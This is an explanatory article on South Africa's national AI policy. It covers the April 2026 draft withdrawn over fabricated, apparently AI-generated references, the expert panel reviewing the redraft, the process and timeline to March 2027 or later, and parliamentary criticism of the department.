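# South Africa's redrafted national AI policy and its delay to March 2027 or later

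## What was announced, and how South Africa makes a national policy

South Africa has no national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, which is writing one under Minister Solly Malatsi, published a draft on 10 April 2026. Malatsi withdrew it sixteen days later because its reference list contained sources that do not exist. At the end of October Jeanette Morwane, a senior official in the department, said that the public would not see the redraft before March 2027. Cabinet, which consists of the President, the Deputy President and the ministers, must first agree to publish it for comment. The department has given no new date for final approval.

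Morwane had made the announcement by 29 October, when Van Rooyen (2026) reported it on the news site TechCentral in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Whitehead (2026) followed two days later on the site iAfrica with *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Some accounts place the announcement in November, perhaps because the policy team was working to a deadline of 30 November and the department had told members of Parliament (MPs) in May that it hoped to reach Cabinet by November.

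The two reports also give March dates for different events. Van Rooyen wrote that the redraft is due before Cabinet "by March 2027", which is when the department should hand it over. Whitehead wrote that Cabinet's approval for comment, which lets the public read the redraft, is "not due before March 2027". Both can hold if the department delivers the text in or shortly before March and Cabinet decides in March or afterwards. In September, Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, had already reported Malatsi's promise that the new draft would be ready "by March". For anyone outside government, the date that matters is Cabinet's decision, which on either wording does not come before March 2027.

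Morwane's job title also varies between reports. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, and TechCentral both called her acting deputy director-general when covering her briefing to MPs in May. An acting deputy director-general temporarily fills the post one rank below the department's most senior civil servant, director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani.

### From the 2024 discussion document to the April 2026 draft

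The redraft is the latest of several documents. According to Mawson (2026), in *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase*, the department released the first public one, a discussion document called the Draft National AI Plan, in April 2024. It also set up an expert advisory council on AI that month. A national AI policy framework came next. Officials date the framework to August 2024, while the entry *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2026) in the policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives October. The department took comments on the framework from 25 October to 29 November, according to Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework*, so the August text probably reached most readers only in October. Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general, told MPs in February 2026 that the framework's drafters had compared the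 strategies of the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda and had studied the European Union's AI Act, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Timeline for SA’s national AI policy revealed*. The full draft policy, which builds on the framework and the comments on it, appeared more than sixteen months after those comments closed. MPs had pressed for a faster timetable, and the consultancy Ellipsis had voiced concern about how long the process was taking. Malatsi answered that consultation in South Africa has many layers and that nobody had delayed the policy on purpose.

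The withdrawn draft was about 86 pages long, according to the law firm Michalsons. It grouped its proposals under six "pillars", from skills training to human-centred deployment, and set a three-year schedule ending in 2027/28. The department meant it as an overarching framework, under which health, finance, telecommunications and other sectors would each get their own strategy.

### The steps, in order

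The department told MPs that a national policy goes through the steps below before it takes effect. The first draft followed these steps until it was withdrawn.

1. The department publishes a discussion document, which sets out the problem and asks for views. It commits the government to nothing.

2. A framework follows, with the broad aims that the full policy will have to fill in. The public comments on this as well.

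3. Officials write the draft policy itself.

4. The draft needs a certificate under the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, a check that its authors have weighed the likely costs and benefits of what they propose. The first draft obtained its certificate in early February 2026.

5. The draft then goes to the "clusters", groups of departments whose work overlaps. The directors-general, the civil servants who head the departments, go first. By 24 February all of their clusters had agreed to the first draft, and the law firm Baker McKenzie took this as a sign of broad support across government. Ministers come next: *South Africa to finalize national AI policy by 2027*, on iAfrica, describes a review by the ministers of the economic cluster and then by a Cabinet committee.

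6. Cabinet decides whether to publish the draft for comment. It did so for the first draft over two sittings, on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026) carried the announcement on 2 April. At this step Cabinet lets the public read a proposal. It does not adopt the proposal.

7. The minister publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. The first draft appeared there nine days after the second Cabinet sitting.

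8. The public comments. The first draft's period was 60 days, ending on 10 June 2026.

9. Officials revise the text in the light of the comments.

10. Cabinet considers the revised text and, if it agrees, adopts it as national policy. In February officials expected to finalise the first draft in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends on 31 March 2027, as Musgrave (2026), in *South Africa’s draft AI policy headed to cabinet*, reported.

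11. Sector strategies, regulations and any new laws come last. The department had pencilled in 2027/28 for regulations and guidelines.

The first draft reached the eighth step. Withdrawing it was also a formal process, and took more than six weeks. Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April, Cabinet approved it in June to allow what SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) called a "rework", and the notice appeared in the Gazette on 12 June. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) quotes the notice, which withdraws the draft "in its entirety effective from the date of publication". The draft therefore formally remained in place until two days after its comment deadline.

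### Where the redraft stands

The policy is at the third step for the second time. Malatsi started the rewrite from the withdrawn text, without first going back to a new framework or another round of public comment. A panel of seven outside experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, reviews that text. Morwane told MPs in May that the panel makes recommendations to the minister and a team in the department does the redrafting.

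When the drafting ends, the panel reads the draft policy and a draft discussion document. Under its terms of reference, as Mzekandaba described them in May, it then gives a final opinion on whether the documents accurately reflect its recommendations and whether any material concerns remain. The opinion is advisory, so an unfavourable one would embarrass the department but not stop it from taking the policy to Cabinet.

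The team's progress is hard to judge from outside. On 24 November, six days before the deadline van Rooyen had reported, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) described how the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them.

It is also unclear whether the redraft needs a new impact certificate and another review by the clusters. The first draft took about seven weeks to get from its certificate to the first of its two Cabinet sittings. At that pace, a text that was ready on 30 November could repeat both checks and still reach Cabinet by March, even with the December holidays. There would be less time to spare if the text were late or several departments wanted changes.

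If Cabinet approved the redraft for comment on 1 March 2027, the earliest day Whitehead's wording allows, the comment period would close around 9 May, assuming the same nine days to reach the Gazette and the same 60 days for comment. Revision and the second Cabinet decision would follow in the 2027/28 financial year. South Africans could therefore first read the redraft in March 2027, but it could not become policy that month unless the government shortened the comment period considerably.

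### A policy is not an Act

A national policy sets out the government's aims and how it plans to pursue them. Cabinet's adoption of the AI policy would not in itself give companies new legal duties. Section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution lets the President and Cabinet develop and implement national policy, and Malatsi published the first draft under that section, according to the Government Gazette's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

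To make an Act, Parliament passes a bill through its two houses, the National Assembly and the National Council of Provinces. The bill becomes an Act when the President signs it, and courts can then enforce the duties in it. An Act can also empower a minister or a regulator to issue regulations, which are more detailed rules that are also binding.

A draft policy has less legal force than either. The law firm Bowmans told its clients that the April draft was "not binding law", though it indicated what the government was thinking. In a passage that UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) reproduced, the department called the draft a work in progress and "a point of departure", and said that the final approach would need extensive consultation with outside experts and interest groups. The distinction is easy to miss, and even the government's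 own news agency, in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), at one point called the document a "bill".

The policy still matters because the department intends to build on it. The department's February timetable put the policy before the regulations, so each month's delay to the policy tends to delay the regulations by about a month. Mawson quotes another firm, PH Attorneys, as hoping that the policy would lay the foundation for a National AI Act. But the department chose to put the policy first, and the law does not require this. Parliament can pass an Act on AI before Cabinet adopts a policy, and in November the National Assembly committee that oversees the department was already considering a proposal for such an Act.

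In late November, after a week-long visit to Silicon Valley, President Cyril Ramaphosa gave the government 90 days to write an AI action plan with four immediate priorities, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan*. SAnews' *Cabinet backs AI drive to boost economic growth and service delivery* (2026) describes it as a plan for practical projects across several sectors, meant to make the country an AI hub. The action plan is separate from the redrafted policy, and finishing it would not bring the redraft closer to Cabinet. The 90 days, counted from the President's return, end in the second half of February 2027, so if both timetables hold, the action plan will be finished before the public can read the redraft.

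## How invented references brought down the first draft

The draft that Malatsi published on 10 April ended with 67 numbered references on the last eight of its 86 pages. In the list printed in the Government Gazette, 28 entries are submissions that companies, public bodies, universities and individuals sent the department about the 2024 framework. The other 39 are mostly journal articles, books, reports and web pages, and at least six of the articles do not exist. The draft had gone through the department, the clusters and two Cabinet sittings without anyone pointing this out.

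### Two checks of the same list

Article One, an organisation that campaigns for public participation in government, came across the problem while seeking a longer comment period. Its director, Tyronne McCrindle, had written to Malatsi to request the extension, arguing among other things that the policy was complex and that the department had given too little background on the effects of AI. According to McCrindle's account in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, someone then told him that the reference list named a journal that does not exist. He checked the list himself and found six sources that looked fabricated. The minister's office replied that it could not commit to an extension. McCrindle wrote back on Friday 24 April, listing the six sources and arguing that the public now needed extra time to check every reference in the document.

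The next day the news site News24 published its own review of all 67 entries, *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), which put the number of invented references at six or more and printed five examples. One was an article called "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa", supposedly by A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh in the South African Journal of Philosophy. The journal's managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, told News24 that it had never published the article or anyone called Burman. Another was a 2023 article in the AI Policy Journal, but News24 found no sign that the journal exists. Editors at two other journals searched for articles that the list attributed to their journals and did not find them. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three of the citations by hand and then with an AI tool, and got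 the same result both times.

Article One and News24 each counted six invented references, but not the same six. MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) reproduces Article One's list, which includes two articles that were not among News24's examples and omits one that was, a piece on digital rights supposedly published in the Journal of African Law. Together, Article One and News24 named seven. News24 did not name its sixth and could not establish the total, so "at least six" is the safe figure, and the true number is probably seven or more.

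All seven are supposed journal articles about AI in Africa. Without them, the draft cited no journal articles about AI in South Africa or anywhere else on the continent. None of the seven has a web address or a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a published article, although most of the other academic entries have one or the other. The first of the seven is fifth on the list, so anyone checking the sources in order would have reached it early.

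### How a language model invents a source

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, including many reference lists. When asked for sources on AI regulation in South Africa, it therefore produces a pair of plausible surnames, a recent year, a title close to the words of the request, a fitting journal, a volume and a page range. But prediction alone does not involve looking the article up, so the model can produce a perfectly formatted citation to an article that does not exist, which specialists call a hallucination.

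Language models usually reproduce citations of famous works correctly, because those citations occur many times in the training text. There is much less scholarship on AI in South Africa, which may be why the false entries are concentrated in that field. Anné Verhoef, a philosopher who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that these models always provide an answer, and that their citations are predictions of what would make a text look credible.

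Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which reduces the risk of invented references but doesn't remove it. As Fourie's test showed, an AI tool can also help catch the error if somebody asks it to check. Excluding the submissions, the department had 39 entries to verify, and one person could probably have checked them in a day or two.

### The withdrawal

The department at first played the matter down, telling News24 that it was reviewing "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance, integrity or direction of the policy. *Withdraw AI policy, Malatsi told, as fake citations row grows* (McLeod, 2026) reported that by Sunday 26 April politicians from across the party divide were calling for the draft's withdrawal. Malatsi withdrew it the same day.

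Malatsi's statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* reprints in full, reversed the department's earlier position. He wrote that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's integrity and credibility. He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He then apologised on SABC News, the public broadcaster's news service. He said he had reviewed the policy many times himself, and MyBroadband quoted him as saying, "We missed this."

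At the end of April, News24 found more than 100 false references in the Department of Home Affairs' white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. According to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026), Home Affairs suspended two officials but stood by the paper's content, arguing that the body of the text did not cite the false sources. Malatsi might have tried a similar defence, since the first 24 footnotes of his draft, which support its definitions and objectives, cite none of the seven articles. But this would have been awkward for a policy that was meant to come with guidelines on the responsible use of AI, an irony Malatsi acknowledged.

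The episode also divided the coalition government. The African National Congress (ANC) called it a "catastrophic" failure and demanded that Malatsi, who belongs to the Democratic Alliance, explain himself to Parliament. MyBroadband pointed out that the ANC's statement did not mention its own ministers, who had approved the draft in Cabinet.

### What the department told MPs

Malatsi and his officials appeared on 26 May before the National Assembly portfolio committee that oversees the department. Parliament of South Africa (2026) had announced that the committee wanted them to explain the withdrawal, how the department would produce a credible replacement, and what consequences those responsible would face.

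Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest report of the briefing. Director-general Jordan-Dyani traced the references to a document from Chile, which officials had translated from Spanish into English and used as background while writing the policy. The drafters of the 2024 framework had studied Chile's strategy among others, so officials' use of a Chilean text is unsurprising. But when the committee's chairperson, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, asked whether the false references in South Africa's policy had come from that document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it and said the question was still part of the investigation.

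The Chilean explanation is hard to accept as it stands. Six of the seven titles mention South Africa, and a Chilean document would have little reason to cite articles on South African law and ethics. Perhaps officials asked ChatGPT to translate or adapt the Chilean text, and it replaced the Chilean references with South African-looking ones. That would fit what Jordan-Dyani told MPs, but it is a guess. Neither Moonstone nor ITWeb, which also covered the briefing, names the document or describes how the officials translated it.

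The use of ChatGPT is better established. Jordan-Dyani told MPs that the two officials the department suspended in April later acknowledged using it to edit the policy. They had not disclosed this during the drafting. Malatsi said that his office had at no stage seen a sign of undeclared AI use, or the kind of note drafts sometimes carry to say that some references are still unverified. He conceded that his office had not checked each reference. He said the AI use only became clear after News24's report prompted internal checks, although Article One had sent him its letter the day before.

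Officials have described the role of AI in three different ways. Jordan-Dyani described it as editing. Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports that Malatsi acknowledged a lack of disclosure about AI use in compiling the references. Earlier in May, while presenting his department's budget, he had told MPs that generative AI "was used irresponsibly during the drafting", as TechCentral reported. Ordinary editing would not add seven articles on AI in Africa to a reference list, so either the officials used ChatGPT for more than editing, or the false references were already in the text before the editing began.

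Malatsi told the committee that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". It had relied on staff to declare their use of AI and had no way to catch those who did not. He and Jordan-Dyani both said that using AI was not itself the offence. The department's remedy was to write internal rules for AI use and bring in the expert panel.

### The formal retraction and the disciplinary case

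Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, announced on 5 June, almost six weeks after Malatsi's statement, that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal. Her explanation was broader than his and did not mention references. SAnews quoted her as saying the rework was to ensure that the policy "achieves its intended goals" and sets national standards on the ethical use of AI.

MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026) said it was unclear why the two-paragraph Gazette notice of 12 June had taken a month and a half. Malatsi signed the notice on 4 June, the day before Ntshavheni's announcement, so he was probably waiting for Cabinet's approval.

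The disciplinary case has not reached a public conclusion. On 30 April the department confirmed that it had placed two officials on precautionary suspension, which is used during an investigation and implies no finding of guilt. It did not name them. The Sunday newspaper Rapport printed two names, citing unnamed government sources. MyBroadband asked the department and both men for comment and got no immediate reply.

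At the May briefing, some MPs worried that the two might become scapegoats. Jordan-Dyani said that the investigation was in its final stages. She said the department had appointed an investigating officer and people to chair the hearings, and intended to finish within 60 days. Counted from the briefing, that deadline was 25 July. ITWeb reported in mid-June that the investigation was still under way. Since then, the department does not appear to have published an outcome or confirmed that the hearings took place. Nor does it appear to have answered Sangoni-Diko's question about Chile, which Jordan-Dyani had left to the investigation.

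Malatsi returned to the subject at the GovTech conference in September, where he said his side had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards, as Schutters reported. Four days later, Whitehead (2026) quoted Malatsi in the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* and called the remark the clearest account yet of the failure. Together, the two remarks suggest that the ministry pressed the department on the policy's content but never checked the reference list.

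That is more specific than "We missed this", and it fits what Malatsi told MPs in May. It also separates his office, which commented on the drafts, from the department, which wrote them. This distinction only partly defends him, because the draft went out for comment under his name.

### Whether AI also shaped the proposals

The department has admitted the false references and the undisclosed use of ChatGPT. It has not publicly established whether ChatGPT or any other program also wrote or altered the proposals.

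Malatsi told MPs in May that until the references came to light, a reasonable share of the policy's substance "had not been widely contested", according to Mzekandaba. This is weak evidence, because the draft had been public for only two weeks and readers can find a proposal acceptable whoever or whatever wrote it. His September account is stronger evidence. If his office did comment closely on successive drafts, people at least considered the proposals and chose to keep them. Lawyers at Fasken also expected the general direction to survive a rewrite, because the 2024 framework was still in place.

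McCrindle drew the opposite conclusion, that the invented sources were a strong sign somebody had used a language model to draft the policy. That is possible, but the references alone are not enough to show it, since an official could have written every proposal unaided and asked a chatbot only for citations. Fourie told News24 that doubts about the references would now extend to the credibility of the whole document, which is a more modest claim and harder to answer.

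The draft's wording is a further clue. In the text that the Government Gazette published, a summary of the plans for the public sector looks like a paraphrase of the detailed version on the next page, with one word swapped for another. "Predictive diagnostics" in the detailed version becomes "diagnosis by prediction" in the summary, and "smart traffic management" becomes "intelligent traffic management". In one place the swap reversed the meaning. The summary includes "Pilot testing AI policies and guidelines to create risks", but the detailed version has pilot testing "to identify risks", which is plainly what the department meant.

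Paraphrasing software produces clumsy text like this, but an official in a hurry might too, and ChatGPT seldom does. The passage suggests that nobody read the final text closely and that the carelessness went beyond the reference list, but it does not show that AI wrote any of the policy. The department could settle that question by publishing its earlier drafts and any surviving record of what the two officials typed into ChatGPT.

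## The case for taking longer

After the withdrawal, Malatsi chose to have outside experts review the whole policy rather than just correct the reference list and take much the same text back to Cabinet. He argues, as do several people outside government, that a policy the public can trust needs more work than a quick fix. He also told MPs in May that the department had to move quickly to avoid a long "policy vacuum". At the time, the department hoped to publish the redraft in January 2027.

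### More than a reference list to fix

A second draft with invented sources would be harder to forgive than the first, because the department now knows the risk. Malatsi told MPs that the false references had put a "very major question mark" over the document's credibility (TechAfrica News, *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal*, 2026). Credibility matters more for a policy than for an Act, because courts can enforce an Act, while a policy works mainly by persuading other departments, regulators and companies to follow it.

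The fear of a second failure does not justify so long a delay, though, if time is the only concern. Suppose a quick repair would have put the draft back before the public in three months, while the full redraft takes at least ten, from the withdrawal to March 2027. If a second failure added another ten months, the full redraft would save time on average only if the quick repair had more than a 70% chance of failing. The real risk was almost certainly much lower, since one person could have checked the list in a day or two. So the case for taking longer depends on how badly a second scandal would damage trust, and even more on whether the proposals themselves needed work.

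Malatsi gave MPs a good reason to doubt the draft policy's proposals as well as its citations. At the May briefing, the discussion turned to whether hiring outside experts amounted to admitting that the government could not lead policy in a field that changes as fast as AI. "The truth of the matter is we don't," he said, according to Moonstone, meaning that the government lacked the capability. His department had just published a plan for a set of new institutions. If its officials lacked the expertise to lead AI policy, correcting the citations would not have improved their proposals.

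According to *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), by the international law firm DLA Piper, the April draft proposed four new bodies for AI: a national commission, an ethics board, a regulator and an ombudsperson. It also proposed an "AI insurance superfund" to compensate people when it is unclear who is liable for harm. The Citizen likened this to the Road Accident Fund, the state body that compensates people injured on the roads. DLA Piper asked who would pay for the superfund, how it would calculate compensation and who would count as an "affected person". It also asked whether companies could contract out of liability and what an AI audit would require. Answering such questions means working out costs, reading existing law and looking at what other countries have tried, which takes months.

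Malatsi weakened this argument when he told the same MPs that much of the substance had not been widely contested. MyBroadband's *Deadline to fix South Africa's botched AI policy announced* (2026) reported that the withdrawn text would therefore serve as the basis for the new one. But a text with sound proposals would hardly need months of expert review. Outside the department, DLA Piper found shortcomings unrelated to the references, and the Academy of Science of South Africa, or ASSAf (2026), wanted clearer concepts and more coherent analysis. Van Rooyen's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (2026) reported that by late July the department itself had moved towards letting individual sectors write their own strategies, so the review had evidently gone well beyond the reference list.

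### The seven members

Rosman said in MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026) that Malatsi chose the panel himself and personally contacted each member. The CSIR, a state research council where one member works, dates the appointment to 1 May, five days after the withdrawal. Malatsi announced the panel to the National Assembly on 12 May. The posts below come mostly from lists by Mzekandaba and MyBroadband.

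| Member | Post | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman (chair) | Professor at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) and director of its Machine Intelligence and Neural Discovery Institute | Machine learning and robotics |
| Vukosi Marivate | Professor at the University of Pretoria and director of its African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence | AI for African languages |
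| Alison Gillwald | Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and the University of Cape Town | Digital policy |
| Heather Irvine | Co-head of the technology sector at the law firm Bowmans | Competition law |
| Tshepo Feela | Commissioner at the National Planning Commission | Development planning |
| Jabu Mtsweni | Head of the information and cyber security centre at the CSIR | Cybersecurity |
| Lufuno Tshikalange | Advocate, Tshikosi Attorneys | Data privacy and cyberlaw |

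Malatsi told MPs that he wanted a balance of academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity in a group small enough to manage, ITWeb reported. Marivate also sits on an expert panel on AI that the United Nations General Assembly set up in 2025, according to the Canadian research funder IDRC. That should help the South African panel compare the country's plans with those of other countries, which is part of its job.

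### Who advises, who writes and who decides

The terms of reference give the panel five tasks, which Mzekandaba set out in May:

1. Assess whether the positions in the withdrawn draft are sound and rest on enough evidence. The panel compares them with international best practice and with a "framing document", in which the department sets out the government's priorities, the constitutional and legislative principles, and the direction of the policy.

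2. Identify the parts that the department should revise, expand or remove, and give reasons.

3. Recommend verified, published sources to replace the fictitious ones and to strengthen the evidence for the policy's main positions.

4. Answer, in writing, specific questions that the minister refers to the panel.

5. Give the final opinion on the finished draft policy and discussion document.

The panel assesses the proposals before it recommends sources, so it can advise the department to drop any for which it finds no good evidence. If it began by finding real articles to fill the gaps, it would be collecting support for conclusions the department had already reached. Its freedom is still somewhat limited, because it has to judge the draft partly against priorities the department set out in the framing document.

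A team in the department writes the redraft, and Malatsi decides how much of the panel's advice to follow before he takes the text to Cabinet. The Citizen reported that the panel was to review the draft theme by theme and consolidate its recommendations before the redrafting began. Morwane told MPs that the department would also consult interested groups outside the panel before the redraft went out for public comment.

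Rosman told MyBroadband in June that the government does not have to do everything the panel says under its terms of reference, and that the panel does not know all the political constraints. He was not yet sure how much influence its advice would have. He planned to settle on some core principles, which he could use to resolve disagreements among the academics and to keep the advice from going out of date as the technology changes.

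There is a good argument for leaving the decision with the minister. Malatsi, unlike the panel's seven volunteers, answers to Parliament, and his department will have to carry out whatever policy Cabinet adopts. He also told MPs that he hoped officials would learn from the experts during the process. The drawback is that the officials who needed the experts' help still write the text. They may misread the advice or drop the parts they find inconvenient, and the panel's final opinion is the main safeguard against both.

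### Unpaid advisers and new rules for staff

The seven members are unpaid, and the department covers only expenses such as transport and venues. This addresses MPs' worries about cost and means no member depends on the department for a fee. But it also means they do the work in their spare time, around demanding jobs, which makes it harder for the department to hold them to a tight schedule.

The department required the panel members to declare conflicts of interest, according to Moonstone. Some of them have ties to the AI industry, as experts in the field often do. Rosman's institute received R17.5 million in research grants from Google in 2025, MyBroadband reported. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, a South African company in which Rosman has also been involved. Irvine's firm advises clients on AI regulation. These ties don't show that the members' advice is biased, and a panel without them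 would probably know less about AI. Publishing the declarations would let readers judge whether any recommendation favours a member's employer or funder.

In his budget speech on 12 May, Malatsi also said that the department would enforce an internal policy on responsible AI use and review how it develops policy, ITWeb reported. Two weeks later, reports of a single briefing differed on the status of these internal rules. Moonstone wrote that the department had begun to develop them, while The Citizen wrote that it had imposed them. Mzekandaba wrote that they had already gone through the department's governance structures. Perhaps a basic version was in force while officials worked on a fuller one.

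Director-general Jordan-Dyani said the rules should require staff to disclose their use of AI and validate its output, and should hold anyone who puts that output into official work accountable for it. She said the department was also working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that other government institutions could use. She noted that the withdrawn policy was supposed to provide the overall framework for such guidance. Home Affairs had false references of its own, which shows that other departments need the guidance too.

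### What others want done with the time

Several outsiders have described the withdrawal as an opportunity, but they would use the time differently. Writing for businesses a week after the withdrawal, DLA Piper thought that the draft focused mostly on governing AI and too little on building an AI industry, and that it would have disappointed South African developers. The firm wanted incentives for AI companies and private funding for computing infrastructure. It also wanted the government to use existing laws where possible, such as the Protection of Personal Information Act, rather than duplicate them, and experts in both AI and law to help draft the later regulations. The panel brings expertise in both fields to the policy itself, but only as advisers. DLA Piper also warned that the path to regulation had become longer and more uncertain.

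ASSAf was more concerned with how the government makes policy. In June it said that South Africa should see the withdrawal as an opportunity rather than a setback. It asked officials to document their methods and sources, disclose their use of AI, and let independent experts examine any policy work informed by AI. It also wanted more support for African languages, local datasets and African scholarship. The request about scholarship is directly relevant to the April error, because the draft cited no genuine journal articles about AI in Africa, and the panel can help by recommending some.

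The opinion pieces are broader. In August, Malisa-van der Walt (2026), a research fellow at Stellenbosch University's Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* that the new draft has to win back the public's trust. On 1 December, Whitehead (2026) argued in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* that rules should be included from the start, not added later. That supports settling more of the detail in the policy itself. DLA Piper similarly complained that the April draft left too many questions for later regulations.

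Rosman wants the redraft to protect people from harm, encourage innovation and build the country's own capabilities, according to Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa's AI policy panel*. He worries most that South Africans will only ever consume AI systems that others built for other societies. He also wanted the process to draw on people from labour, industry and civil society, who are thinly represented on a panel of mostly academics and lawyers.

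The extra months have not produced a full answer on jobs. DLA Piper had asked for attention to job losses and retraining. On 26 November, four days before the redrafting team's deadline, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair* that Rosman thinks the policy cannot yet fully address the losses he expects. That could be a reason to take longer still, although nobody knows how quickly AI will replace workers in South Africa, and another few months would probably not settle it. A policy that the government reviews regularly may be better than one it holds back until the answer is clear.

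### Would the safeguards have caught the April error?

A rule that staff must disclose their use of AI would have worked only if the two suspended officials had obeyed it. The disciplinary case could convince some of their colleagues that hiding AI use is too risky, and others that it is safer to say nothing. According to ITWeb, Malatsi told MPs that the department needs internal checks for staff who fail to disclose, whether on purpose or not.

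Reference checks have to cover every document. Moonstone reported that Jordan-Dyani wanted stronger verification where staff use AI tools. But if officials verify references only when a colleague has declared using AI, they still depend on disclosure, and the April draft would have passed. Checking every reference would have caught the error. It would also catch a false reference that an official copied from somebody else's work, which Jordan-Dyani thought might have happened with the Chilean document.

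The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University treats checking and disclosure as separate duties in its principles for officials who use language models, which it developed after a webinar with the Presidency. Under "rigour", officials verify every claim a model produces. Under "transparency", they tell the public about AI's role in proportion to its influence on a decision. The lab also wants civil servants to remain able to do essential policy work without AI. That principle addresses the lack of expertise that Malatsi admitted to, though it would not have exposed the false references.

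The panel would probably have noticed something wrong if it had read the original reference list. The invented articles that Article One and News24 identified were all about AI in Africa, and Marivate and Gillwald know that field well enough to wonder why they had never come across any of them. But it is not clear that anyone has told the panel to read the new list. Malatsi told MPs that the panel would "authenticate all references", according to The Citizen, but its five tasks are narrower. They include recommending replacements for the fictitious sources and later saying whether the finished text reflects the panel's advice. If an official added a false reference during the redrafting, the panel could raise it as a serious concern in its final opinion, but the terms of reference do not explicitly require it to check the list again.

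Unpaid service and conflict-of-interest declarations guard against advisers with something to gain, so they would have made no difference in April. Training might have taught the two officials that chatbots invent sources, but they would still have had to act on it. A more reliable safeguard would be for one named official to open every source in the final list, confirm that it exists and supports the text that cites it, and sign for the result. That would take days rather than months, and it would work even if nobody admitted to using ChatGPT.

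## The case against the way the redraft is handled

Critics of the redraft say Malatsi and his department are repeating the conditions in which the April error went unnoticed, by having a small group work on a text that neither MPs nor the public can see. Few of these critics dispute that South Africa needs an AI policy.

Much of this criticism comes from Parliament, where party rivalry influences the debate. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance (DA), while Sangoni-Diko, who chairs the portfolio committee, belongs to the ANC. The two parties are rivals but govern together in the Government of National Unity, a coalition in which Malatsi has held his post since July 2024. The ANC MPs who oversee Malatsi have a political reason to emphasise his failings, and he has one to emphasise those of his officials. These motives don't make the arguments wrong, and an MP from an opposition party,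 uMkhonto weSizwe, also questioned Malatsi in May.

### The ANC's three demands

The ANC's study group on communications, made up of the party's MPs who work on that subject, responded two days after Malatsi announced the withdrawal. Its whip, Shaik Imraan Subrathie, issued three demands, set out in the ANC Parliamentary Caucus' *Statement on Minister Malatsi’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

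1. Malatsi should appear before the portfolio committee as soon as possible and account for how the department came to publish a policy with fabricated references.

2. He should give Parliament a full account of the internal review, naming the officials responsible for drafting and quality control, and explain what disciplinary steps would follow.

3. The department should commit to "a genuine consultative process driven by human expertise and rigorous evidence" when it redrafted the policy.

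The study group had been about to consult experts and interest groups, and planned to submit their views before the comment period closed on 10 June. The withdrawal left it without a current text to discuss, though it could still have asked people what a new draft should contain.

Malatsi wrote to Sangoni-Diko on the day of the ANC's statement, offering to explain himself. According to *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament* (Mzekandaba, 2026), the department said his letter went out first. The two sides differed mainly over timing. The ANC wanted him to appear at the earliest opportunity, while Malatsi asked for a hearing once the investigation and a plan to correct the failure were complete. The committee heard him four weeks later, when the plan was ready but the investigation was not. The hearing met the first demand, but the second and third are still in dispute.

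### A thin account, and two officials to blame

At the hearing on 26 May, MPs called the department's presentation "brief" and said it fell short of what they needed, ITWeb reported. They felt it focused on remedies and passed over what had happened.

Director-general Jordan-Dyani said she was limiting what she disclosed because public service rules and labour law governed the disciplinary case, and because she wanted the process to be fair. This is a good reason to withhold names and evidence, but a weaker reason to leave out which units read the draft, what each was supposed to check, and whether anyone was responsible for checking the references. The department could have explained how the review worked without prejudging the two suspended officials. Some of the detail was missing, though, because the hearing was held before the investigation had finished.

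MPs also doubted that only two people were to blame, since the draft had passed through several stages of review and approval. Jordan-Dyani denied that the department was looking for scapegoats and said the aim was accountability, according to Moonstone. Malatsi had told the SABC in April that he took responsibility for the lack of "robust oversight", according to *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

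Some critics thought an admission was not enough. The news site Inside Politics quoted a speaker named Kobe as saying that any minister who had signed such a document "would have long resigned". Malatsi replied by defending his wider programme, including his work to develop credible policies for new technologies.

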